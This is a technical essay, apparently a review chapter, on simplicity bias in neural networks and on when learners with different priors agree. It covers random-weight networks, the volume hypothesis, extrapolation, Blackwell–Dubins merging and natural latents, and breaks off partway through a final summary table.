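Suppose a narrow network with 10 numerical inputs and 3 hidden units assigns the true labels. A wide network has the same inputs but 100 hidden units, and neither has constant terms. Each weight takes one of 256 values, including zero, with equal probability. For the wide network to compute the narrow one's function, it is enough that three of its hidden units have the right weights and that the other 97 have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those 97 units can be anything. This fixes 130 of the wide network's 1,100 weights, so random weights compute the narrow network's function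 with a probability of at least

$$256^{-130} = 2^{-1040}.$$

A single complete setting of the weights has probability $2^{-8800}$. Redundancy makes the narrow network's function far more probable than that, but still too improbable for any experiment to draw.

Buzaglo and colleagues use this to bound the error of a learner that draws random networks until one fits all the training labels. The narrow network's function always fits, so the learner needs at most about $2^{1040}$ draws on average. In effect, it chooses from a list of that many functions, drawn before it saw the data. In the example, about 7,300 training examples are enough for an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent probability. A standard bound that counts every setting of the wide network's weights gives about 61,000.

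The guarantee is useful only if a sufficiently narrow network can produce the true labels, which is an assumption about the world. The function a narrow network computes also need not be simple in the Lempel–Ziv sense. The proof allows any unit that outputs zero when its summed input is zero, including sine units, and a few sine units with large weights can switch between labels very rapidly. The bias is towards functions that a small network of the same type can compute.

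### Depth and constant functions

Adding layers can strengthen a bias at first, but adding more can make it useless. Fink calculates this effect exactly for a simplified machine in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*. Each layer has $k$ nodes, and each node computes a function of all $k$ nodes in the layer below, chosen uniformly at random. With two inputs there are 16 possible functions, and the table shows how their probabilities change as the machine gets deeper.

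| Function | No added layers | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0, or always 1 (each) | 6.3% | 16.6% | 24.9% | 31.2% |
| Each of the eight functions with one 1 or one 0 among its four labels, such as "both inputs are 1" | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Each of the six functions with two 1s, such as "copy the first input" | 6.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

A new layer at the bottom sends each input to a random row of the old table of labels, so each label in the new table is a copy of a random label from the old one. If the old table has two 0s and two 1s, the four new labels are all the same with probability 1/8. Once all the labels are equal, further layers cannot make them differ, so as layers are added the machine eventually computes a constant.

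Before that happens, the total probability of the other functions becomes roughly equal for every possible number of 1s. An individual function with few 1s or few 0s is then far more probable than a balanced one, because fewer functions share the same total. The constant functions come to dominate at a depth of around $2^k$ layers, or 128 for seven inputs.

Fink describes the intermediate pattern as a bias towards simplicity, but a function's probability depends only on its number of 1s. With seven inputs, a function that copies the last input is as probable as a patternless function that also has 64 ones. At intermediate depths, both have only about a ninth of the probability they would have under the even prior. In their supplement, Mingard and colleagues cite earlier results in which real networks computed 0101…, the function that copies the last input, much more often than the average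 balanced function. Fink's result explains why a network might favour lopsided labels, but not why it would favour patterns such as copying.

### Networks without a simplicity bias

The bias also depends on the network's components, as Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) show in *Neural Redshift*. They gave random networks two numerical inputs and evaluated them on a grid, so that each function became a greyscale image. They measured complexity by Lempel–Ziv compression, by how rapidly the image varied, and by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it. The three measures largely agreed.

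Nearly all ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, bell-curve or sine units, the functions became sharply more complex as the networks got deeper or the weights larger. Multiplying all the weights and constant terms of a single ReLU layer by eight only multiplies its output by eight, so the output keeps the same shape. With tanh, large weights push most of the units' weighted sums to the flat ends of the curve, where the output is close to −1 or 1, with an abrupt step between them. Many layers of such steps can give neighbouring inputs unrelated outputs.

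Other common components also affected complexity. Residual connections, as in a ResNet, kept it low for every type of unit. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together raised complexity, but the network's width made no difference.

Teney and colleagues also built a network that adds up waves of fixed frequencies, with random weights that give no frequency an advantage. The images it produced looked like white noise. The network can be trained by the usual method, but they found it "practically useless" because it has no bias towards any level of complexity. This is a counterexample to the idea that neural networks favour simple functions by nature. That bias more plausibly comes from the components that engineers have kept because they worked. Nor is it always an advantage, since Teney and colleagues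 report that a bias towards more complex functions can help with tasks such as modular arithmetic.

They also found that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity, and that changing the transformer's components changes how complex the sequences are. Goldblum and colleagues had already reported a preference for low complexity in language models with random weights. Both findings concern compressible output, so they are weak evidence that transformers favour short programs.

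## Experiments that vary architecture, training method and data

Networks with random weights already favour some functions, and the architecture affects which ones. The training method and the data also influence what a network learns. If these influences combine into a bias that most networks share, one design could handle many kinds of problem. Otherwise, each network has its own bias, and engineers have to keep matching the network to the problem.

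Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks are biased towards low complexity too, so the same networks can succeed in unrelated fields.

### Random labels cannot be compressed

A model that predicts labels well can be used to compress them, since labels with a high predicted probability get short codes. Someone who has the inputs can recover the labels from these codes and a description of the model. But labels chosen by coin flips almost certainly have no short description, so no model with a short description can fit them well.

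Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a no free lunch theorem. Suppose $n$ labels are drawn evenly from $C$ classes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $q$ satisfies

$$\text{CE}(q) \ge \ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\left(K(q) + 2\log_2 K(q) + \log_2\tfrac{1}{\delta} + c\right),$$

where $\text{CE}(q)$ is the classifier's average logarithmic loss on these labels, $\ln C$ is the loss from pure guessing, and $c$ is a small constant. With a million labels, two classes and a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe, the classifier can beat guessing by only about 1 per cent, except with a probability of one in a thousand.

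This theorem is about how well a model fits labels it has already seen. A large enough network can still memorise a million random labels, because describing that network takes about a million bits, and the bound then no longer limits how well it can fit them. Wolpert's theorem covers that case, since the memorised labels don't help the network predict the labels of new inputs.

Compression can also test whether real data fit the theorems' assumption of a uniform distribution. Goldblum and colleagues used standard software to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 megabytes after random shuffling. They also used trained networks to compress the labels of tables and photographs far below their normal size. Such compression would be astronomically unlikely if these datasets came from a uniform distribution. Few people claimed that they did, and the result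 doesn't show which non-uniform distribution would be right.

### Image networks applied to tables

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. This design suits photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong together and an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Goldblum and colleagues tried such networks on tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, so whether two features were adjacent had no meaning. The networks still predicted the labels well.

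To explain why, they used a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for any classifier $h$ and $n$ independent training examples:

$$\text{error}(h) \le \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $K(h)$ is the length of a self-delimiting description of $h$, one that marks its own end. If the network compresses to 10,000 bits, the second term is about 6 percentage points with a million examples and about 19 points with 100,000. On the tables, the bounds came close to the errors that Goldblum and colleagues measured on new data. They conclude that a preference for simple functions accounts for almost all of the networks' success.

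The conclusion is a little too strong. The short descriptions are partly a product of special training meant to produce them, in which the weights could vary only along 250 to 2,000 random directions and were then rounded. The experiment shows that an image network has short, accurate solutions for these tables, but not that ordinary training would favour them. It also doesn't compare image networks with methods designed for tables, so it doesn't show how much their unsuitable design hurt their performance.

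### Language models before and after training

Goldblum and colleagues also measured the probabilities that language models assign to number sequences. They built the sequences from small formulas that combine the number 2 and the position $i$ by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the code for its shortest formula. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to more complex sequences, and this effect was stronger in its larger versions.

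GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of text, so this result can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. Goldblum and colleagues therefore generated strings of 0s and 1s with trained and untrained versions of the smaller GPT-2. They measured a string's complexity by the length of the shortest piece that produces it when repeated, so 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. In a million ten-digit strings from untrained models, which have random weights, simple strings were exponentially more common than complex ones.

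They then drew 100,000 strings of 100 symbols from each source.

| Source of the strings | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Fair coin | 98.4 |
| GPT-2 with random weights (all three sizes) | 98.0 |
| Trained GPT-2, base | 60.8 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.4 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.3 |

The gap between a model with random weights and a fair coin is too consistent to be chance, but it is only about 0.4 out of 98. Training on text lowers the average by another 37 to 52. On this measure, nearly all of a trained model's preference for simple strings comes from training.

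The measure may understate the effect of the architecture because it counts only exact repetition. A string of 99 zeros followed by a 1 gets the maximum score of 100, although it is simple. Still, these figures only weakly support the claim that language models start out with a strong general bias towards simplicity.

### One learner for small and large datasets

Engineers often choose a small network when they have little data and a large one when they have a lot. Goldblum and colleagues think this is unnecessary in principle, because our beliefs about how the world produced the data shouldn't depend on how many examples we collected. They recommend a flexible learner with a soft bias, meaning that it can represent complicated functions but prefers simple ones.

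They first tried this with polynomials. A high-degree polynomial normally overfits a few noisy points, so they added a penalty that grows with the square of each term's degree. The penalised polynomial did about as well as or better than a low-degree one on small samples and an unpenalised high-degree one on large samples.

Another experiment combined two image networks: GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a larger transformer with fewer built-in assumptions about images. The combination gives ViT's output a weight of $c$ and GoogLeNet's a weight of $1-c$, with a penalty proportional to $c^2$, so it relies on the transformer only if that improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 50,000 training images each, and ImageNet has over a million.

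| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matches the better network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and falls 3 points short of it on CIFAR-100, so one learner can work well on both small and large datasets. But the experiment is also evidence against a single shared bias. When trained on the same 50,000 images, the two architectures differ by 22 points on CIFAR-10, which is hard to explain if their biases are nearly the same. The combination also works only because Goldblum and colleagues decided beforehand to treat GoogLeNet as the simpler network.

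Choosing between architectures automatically would avoid that decision. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if cross-validation picked one of 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, the chosen model's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its validation error, with over 99 per cent probability. This helps only if the list contains a good model.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, returned to soft biases in a 2025 position paper, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Ebtekar and colleagues cite it when discussing soft preferences, and don't dispute Goldblum's claim that data and networks share structure. They ask what the complexity is measured relative to, and why the next problem should be simple in the same sense. If someone answers that networks have done well on past problems, Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem about sequences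 of problems applies, because past successes are compatible with any next problem.

### Short programs that transformers learn badly

A transformer that Shaw and colleagues trained on parity in the usual way did little better than guessing on longer strings, even though a short program can compute parity. This suggests that networks don't favour short programs in general. Goldblum and colleagues cite similar failures. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure, where a rule applies to its own results. Liu and colleagues found that transformers learn shortcuts for such problems that generalise badly.

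Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to the fixed amount of computation a transformer does on each input. A rule that takes one line of ordinary code can therefore be complicated for a transformer, which limits what "simple" can mean in their argument.

### Gradient descent compared with random search

Gradient descent, the usual training method, could favour some solutions over others because of the path it takes through the possible weights. Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this effect matters little. According to their volume hypothesis, the weight settings that fit the training data and also do well on new data take up far more volume than those that fit only the training data, so almost any method that finds a fit will probably find one that generalises. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes a version in which volume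 is the main influence, apart from the loss, on the kinds of network that gradient descent produces.

The direct test is to draw random weights until a network fits the training data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews the conflicting results. In 2021 Mingard and colleagues argued that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling from the network prior, but under strong assumptions such as infinite width. Peleg and Hein ran the test in 2024 with two classes and at most 32 training examples. Their random networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Peleg and Hein attributed Chiang's more favourable results to the choice of initial weights and the scaling of the loss.

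Drawing networks at random until one fits the data quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. If a network's answers were independent guesses among ten classes, it would fit 30 examples with probability $10^{-30}$ and 600 examples with probability $10^{-600}$. Real networks are less erratic, but the number of draws needed still rises steeply. Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used methods from molecular physics to estimate how much of the weight space gives each level of accuracy. In many of their models, the most common kind of network that fit the data did about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, or better, although in one example the effect vanished when the network was wide enough.

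Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights, so there are $2^{75958}$ settings, and they estimated how many of these give each combination of training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Their method is a random walk:

1. Flip a few weights and measure the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
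2. Accept the change with probability $\min(1,\, g(A,Q)/g(A',Q'))$, where $g$ is the current estimate of the number of settings with those accuracies.
3. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands by a factor above 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, make the factor smaller and continue.

The walk would return too often to common combinations if their estimates were not large, so the estimates end up roughly proportional to the true numbers. Pakman and colleagues used this method on images of digits and clothing, with three architectures and 30, 300 or 600 training images. They compared the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly with the test accuracy gradient descent reached. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training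 set grew.

This reconciles the earlier results fairly well and suggests that the training method matters most when data are scarce. But a shrinking gap doesn't prove that the method's own bias has disappeared. Each extra example rules out more functions for both methods, so their results could converge even if their biases still differ. Networks with weights of 1 and −1 are also unusual, and 600 images is a small training set.

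The shape of the network also affects whether the volume hypothesis holds. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified network that multiplies several matrices together. It proves that the hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth, so gradient descent is necessary for good generalisation in that case. The hypothesis holds when the network is deep compared with its width.

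Other researchers measure volumes around individual solutions. They train one network on correct data and another on the same data plus examples with wrong labels. The second network reaches a "poisoned" solution that fits the original data but generalises badly. If the poisoned solution occupies much less volume, that would explain why normal training doesn't find it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that this comparison can mislead, because many small regions of good solutions can add up to a large total volume.

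Goldblum and colleagues attribute good generalisation to the architecture more than to the training method, partly because networks still generalise well when every training step uses all the data instead of a random batch. This shows that the randomness of the usual method is unnecessary, but training on all the data still follows the gradient, so gradient descent itself may contribute.

Even if volume partly explains generalisation, it can't be the whole explanation. Pakman and colleagues note that whether a function generalises well depends on the true labels of new inputs, which the network's volumes don't determine. Reversing the correct labels of all the unseen inputs would leave the volumes unchanged, but the common solutions would then do badly. They therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, which helps when the true function is simple in the same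 sense.

### Training on random programs

An engineer can also try to supply a universal bias through the training data. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs whose running time was limited. They wanted a network that approximates Solomonoff's predictor on any sequence it receives, without further changes to its weights.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends this by having a second network, the generator, choose the programs. The generator writes programs in a tiny universal language, and the learner learns to predict their output one byte at a time. Both networks are transformers that start from random weights and train on no natural data.

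Choosing useful programs is the hard part. To set the generator's reward, Cowsik and colleagues calculate how each program's output would change the learner's weights and compare this with how the weights have moved over roughly the second half of training so far. Random output should push the weights in unrelated directions, and output the learner has mastered should hardly move them, so the generator is rewarded most for programs that extend what the learner has recently been learning. Rewarding output for being hard to predict would fail, because a program can simply add random bytes.

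They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Its loss fell predictably as they spent more computing power, following the formula

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing and $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted separately for each kind of data. They report that the rates of improvement are comparable to those of models trained directly on natural data.

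When Cowsik and colleagues instead trained on programs drawn from a fixed, Solomonoff-style prior over the same language, the loss fell much more slowly. Each symbol in a program is one of 18 instructions or an end marker, so a particular program with nine instructions has a probability of $19^{-10}$, or about one in 6 trillion. Many programs may perform the same useful computation, but random sampling will still miss most structures that need more than a few instructions. A universal prior gives every program some probability, but the experiment suggests that this can help little with a realistic amount of training.

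Synthetic data from random grammars, which have nested phrases like those of language, helped a lot with text and similar data but less consistently with other kinds. So the choice of synthetic data gives the learner a bias that suits some kinds of natural data better than others.

Cowsik and colleagues made small use of natural data, choosing settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on web text and DNA. The results for images and sound are therefore a cleaner test. The researchers also chose the generator's reward after trying several at small scale.

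Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the data alone can't explain why a learner generalises well. A learner can fit any number of program outputs, even ones drawn from a universal prior, and still continue a new sequence in any way. The architecture or training method must therefore be biased towards the correct continuations. Cowsik and colleagues used the same type of transformer throughout, so their comparisons measure the effect of the data but not of the architecture.

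### Predictions outside the range of the data

A bias that works well on new inputs similar to the training data may fail on inputs further away. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate this with the sine function and the polynomial

$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ the two never differ by more than 0.007. At $3\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

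Aguilar and colleagues trained several methods on values of $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. The methods included SINDy, which looks for an equation with few terms, and TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tables. Some received $x$, and others received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$.

| True function | Method | Input | Error within the range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
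| Sine | Neural network | $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Sine | Neural network | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Sine | TabPFN | $x$ | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| Sine | TabPFN | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sine | SINDy | $x$ | 0.0% | over 9,999% |
| Polynomial | SINDy | $x$ | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two neural networks have the same architecture and the same error within the training range, so this error can't be used to predict which one will extrapolate. SINDy's preference for short equations in $x$ suits the polynomial but makes it fail badly on the sine. The example favors the networks that succeed, because one of their inputs is already the answer.

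The functions $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$ are equal at 1 and 2 and stay close in between, but at 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues added noise to values of each function for $x$ between 1 and 2, then took logarithms and fitted straight lines. Taking logarithms of both $x$ and the output turns $x^2$ into a straight line, and taking the logarithm of the output alone does the same for $4^{x-1}$. With the matching transformation, the errors between 2 and 10 were 3.2 per cent for $x^2$ and 12.8 per cent for $4^{x-1}$. With the transformations swapped, the errors were over 9,999 per cent for $x^2$ and 99.8 per cent for $4^{x-1}$.

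With noisy data, Aguilar and colleagues can bound how well any test distinguishes two such functions. Suppose they differ by $\varepsilon$ within the range, as a root-mean-square average, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Given $n$ observations, every test has a probability of at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

of being right for at least one of the two functions, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\varepsilon$ is a hundredth of $\sigma$, this is 52 per cent with 100 observations and 69 per cent with 10,000. A million observations could settle the matter for this pair. But other pairs agree exactly within the range and separate only outside it, and no number of observations within the range can tell those apart.

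The no free lunch theorems average over all functions, so they no longer apply once we make an assumption such as smoothness. The argument by Aguilar and colleagues uses only two smooth functions, so their result still holds for a learner that already favours smooth functions. A bias can be strong enough to predict well within the range of the data without determining the predictions beyond it.

Pretraining can supply the missing preference, which may or may not suit the data. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine with an error of 8.9 per cent from the raw values alone. It also continued the polynomial data as a sine wave, with an error of 99.8 per cent.

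## Proofs about when learners with different priors agree

Two of the networks trained on the sine function had the same small error within the range of their data and very different errors outside it. Whether such learners have "converged" depends on what the word means. It can mean that:

- they give nearly the same probabilities to the next item in the stream of data they both observe;
- they give the same labels to inputs that the stream has not contained and may never contain;
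- they describe the data with the same internal concepts, or with concepts that translate into each other;
- they have the same beliefs about what is true, including claims about causes that nobody observes.

When defenders of the universal prior say that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, they are usually talking about the data stream. The best-known proof of this kind is older than the universal prior.

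### Merging of opinions

Suppose a coin's probability of giving a 1 is either 0.5 or 0.7 on every toss. One learner starts out 90 per cent confident that it is 0.5, and another starts out 90 per cent confident that it is 0.7. The first learner gives a 1 on the first toss a probability of 0.52, and the second gives it 0.68. After 100 tosses with 70 1s, both give a 1 on the next toss a probability of about 0.70. A third learner, who was certain from the start that the coin is fair, gives a probability of 0.5 after any number of tosses.

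David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version in 1962. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two learners' priors over infinite sequences. Suppose $Q$ gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under $P$, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability 1 according to $P$,

$$\sup_A\,\bigl|P(A \mid x_1\ldots x_t) - Q(A \mid x_1\ldots x_t)\bigr| \to 0.$$

The supremum covers every event $A$ that concerns the sequence, so the learners come to agree about the whole future, not just the next outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies this to the hypothesis that all ravens are black, which is an event if the sequence records the colours of ravens. A learner whose prior dominates the true distribution assigns this hypothesis a probability that converges to its probability under the true distribution.

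Agreement about only the next outcome is called weak merging and is easier to achieve. Suppose one learner assigns probability 1/2 to a 1 on every toss, and another assigns it $1/2 + 1/(4\sqrt{t})$ on toss $t$. By toss 10,000 they differ by only 0.0025. But these small differences add up to unlimited evidence, so however many tosses they have seen, there is some event about the infinite future to which one learner gives probability 1 and the other 0.

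*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the theorem's condition is essentially necessary. If it fails, one learner's probabilities for some events shrink to zero while the other's stay above a fixed level, which cannot happen if their opinions merge. Learners who end up agreeing must therefore have started with something in common, which *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) describes as shared basic modelling assumptions about the process they observe.

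The "probability 1" in the theorem is also the first learner's own probability. Sterkenburg mentions a reading on which each predictor in a mixture assigns probability 1 in advance to the mixture's predictions converging to its own. That assignment can be misplaced, and learners who agree can both be wrong. After $k$ 1s in $t$ bits, Laplace's rule gives the next bit a probability of $(k+1)/(t+2)$ of being 1, and a more cautious version might use $(k+5)/(t+10)$. The two rules' predictions converge to each other on every sequence, but on 010101… both stay near 1/2 forever and never pick up the alternating pattern.

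### Two universal priors on the same data

A universal prior dominates every computable source, so the theorem applies to data from any such source once the prior's probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. With probability 1, predictions from priors based on machines A and B both converge to the source's probabilities, and therefore to each other. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) reports that the convergence to the source is rapid.

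The dominance bound shows how rapid. Suppose it limits the prior's regret against the source to $b$ bits. Each prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.0288 bits to the expected regret, so the expected number of such predictions is at most

$$\frac{b}{0.0288} \approx 35\,b.$$

With $b = 1{,}000$, this is about 35,000 predictions. That is few for a language model trained on trillions of words, but far too many for a scientist with fifty measurements. The bound also doesn't limit when the bad predictions occur. If a source behaves one way for a billion steps and then changes, all of the bad predictions can come after the change.

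### Sequences on which the predictions never converge

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions whose combined probability is zero. Laplace's rule and its cautious variant have no exceptions, but universal priors do. In his 2018 thesis, Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine there is another universal machine and an infinite sequence on which their predictions never converge. His 2026 chapter cites this theorem for the stronger claim that such sequences exist for every pair of Solomonoff predictors. The thesis version is safer, because two priors that differ only in the probability they give to the first bit make identical predictions from the second bit on.

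These sequences are hard to find because each universal prior's total loss stays within a constant of the other's on every sequence. Two predictors can satisfy this and still disagree infinitely often if the differences in their losses cancel out. Suppose one always assigns probability 1/2 to a 1, and the other does the same except at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it assigns 0.6. At these positions, the second predictor's loss is 0.26 bits lower than the first's when a 1 occurs and 0.32 bits higher when a 0 occurs. If about 55 per cent of these bits are 1s, suitably spread out, the difference in total loss stays bounded. With a fair coin, the second predictor loses about 0.03 bits more on average at each of these positions, so its excess loss eventually exceeds any constant. A universal prior can therefore make such predictions forever only on sequences that have a total probability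 of zero under the coin.

Sterkenburg's proof relies on a sequence that Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik constructed in 2007. The sequence is random in the sense of Per Martin-Löf, meaning it passes every computable statistical test, yet the predictions of some universal prior don't converge on it. Such tests therefore can't rule out these exceptions. For computable priors, by contrast, *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* proves that if a sequence satisfies all the computable statistical laws of a given prior, that prior merges weakly on it with every other computable prior that was sufficiently close to begin with.

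An exception with probability zero matters little in practice if a computable source generates the data. It matters more to someone who wants a guarantee that holds for every sequence, and such a guarantee was part of the dominance bound's appeal.

### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's method depends on the choice of machine, and no computer can run it. Its defenders answer the first objection by saying that predictions based on different machines converge, and the second by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that they can't give both answers, because such approximations do not always converge with one another.

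Putnam's diagonal argument can be used to construct two predictors that continue to disagree however much data they share. For any computable predictor $p$, there is a computable sequence $x$ on which $p$ never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. A second predictor $q$ starts with half its weight on $p$ and half on the hypothesis that the data will be exactly $x$. After ten bits of $x$, $p$ has given the data a probability of at most 1/1,024, so $q$ is more than 99.9 per cent confident of the next bit. From then on, the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the next bit differ by more than 0.499, even though the source is computable.

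The absolute continuity condition holds in only one direction here. Everything possible under $p$ is possible under $q$, so someone who believes $p$ is certain that the two will come to agree. But $q$ gives $x$ a probability of at least 1/2 and $p$ gives it zero, so someone who believes $q$ assigns a probability of 1/2 to permanent disagreement.

A defender could object that $p$ is a poor approximation and require all approximations to be mixtures over the same list of computable sources, with any positive weights. Two such mixtures assign probability zero to the same events, so they merge on data from every source on the list. This is a reasonable response for engineers who share a list, but it doesn't remove the dilemma, because the agreement now comes from the list and another group could choose one that contains $x$. The ideal predictors didn't need a shared list because each of them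 covers every computable source.

### Unseen inputs

The modulo-19 example shows how little these results imply about a small problem. One more observation separates $f_1$ from $f_2$, since $f_2$ is wrong if the label of 0 turns out to be 0. But the rule

$$g(x) = x + x(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits all four labels and disagrees with $f_1$ at each of the other 15 inputs. If someone reveals another label and it agrees with $f_1$, multiplying the added product by one more factor gives a new rule that fits all five and disagrees with $f_1$ everywhere else. This works until all 19 labels are known. Two learners with suitable priors can therefore agree on every observation so far and disagree about every input that remains, at every stage. The merging theorem doesn't apply, since it describes what happens as the data grow without limit and here the data run out.

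Infinite data helps only with the kinds of inputs that appear in it. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, but only even ones ever appear, always with the label 0. One learner believes that every number has the label 0, and another believes that the label is the remainder after division by 2. They make the same prediction at every step but would give opposite labels to every odd number. This is consistent with the theorem, because no event in the stream reveals the difference.

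If examples are instead drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the next example may well have an input the learners haven't seen, so merging implies that they will mostly agree about new inputs from that distribution. They can still disagree about any input to which the distribution gives no probability, as the networks trained on the sine function did beyond $\pi$.

### Concepts that translate

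Learners who make the same predictions may still explain the data differently. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly see pairs of coin tosses. Alice believes that for each pair someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it twice, and that one coin gives a 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Bob believes that the first toss is fair and that the second copies it with probability 0.82. Both give the pairs 11 and 00 a probability of 0.41 each, and 10 and 01 a probability of 0.09 each, so no number of pairs can settle which of them is right. Bob's model has no variable that identifies Alice's coin. In his model the second toss depends on the first toss instead, and guessing the coin from the first toss would be wrong one time in ten.

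Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when Alice can be sure that her concept will translate. They call an unobserved variable in a model a latent. They assume that Alice and Bob already give the same probabilities to the observable variables $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each has a latent that fully explains the connection between the two. This second assumption, called mediation, means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the latent $\Lambda$ is known:

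$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies a redundancy condition, which requires that either observable is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is a function of every mediating latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, each observable determines its value. The observables can share information only through Bob's latent, so his latent must determine the value too. For the converse, Bob can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, because the two are independent once either is known. Alice's latent must be a function of his in both cases, so each observable must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

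The translation may work in only one direction. Suppose each observable consists of a shared bit and a private random bit. Alice's latent is the shared bit, and Bob's is the whole of $X_1$. Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not the reverse, because the shared bit doesn't reveal the private bit in $X_1$. If both latents are natural, however, each determines the other.

Exact natural latents are rare because they exist only when the observables are independent given some quantity that each observable alone determines with certainty. Alice's coin doesn't meet this condition, because a single toss doesn't identify it. If she and Bob saw two batches of 1,000 tosses of the same coin, either batch would identify it almost perfectly, and the coin would be an approximate natural latent.

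A version of the theorem covers such cases. If mediation holds to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits for each of two observables, Bob's latent leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell work out an example with a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether 0 or 1 was more common in each. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other's majority is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

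Temperature is a more familiar example. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large region gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of distant regions are roughly independent once the temperature is known. Two physicists who make the same predictions about such regions should therefore be able to translate "temperature" between their theories, even if those theories otherwise differ.

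The theorem assumes much of what one might hope to prove about learners with different biases. Alice and Bob must already agree on the probabilities of the observables and on how to divide the data into $X_1$ and $X_2$. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. The translation might be very hard to compute, and Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents. The theorem does not prove that learners will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect it. For example, a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observables, which would suit a system with limited capacity. They also cite the similarity observed between networks' internal representations as a motivation for the theory.

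### What each theorem supports

| Result | What it assumes | What the learners come to share |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell–Dubins theorem | The second learner rules out nothing that the first considers possible | Predictions about the whole future of the data stream, with probability 1 according to the first learner |
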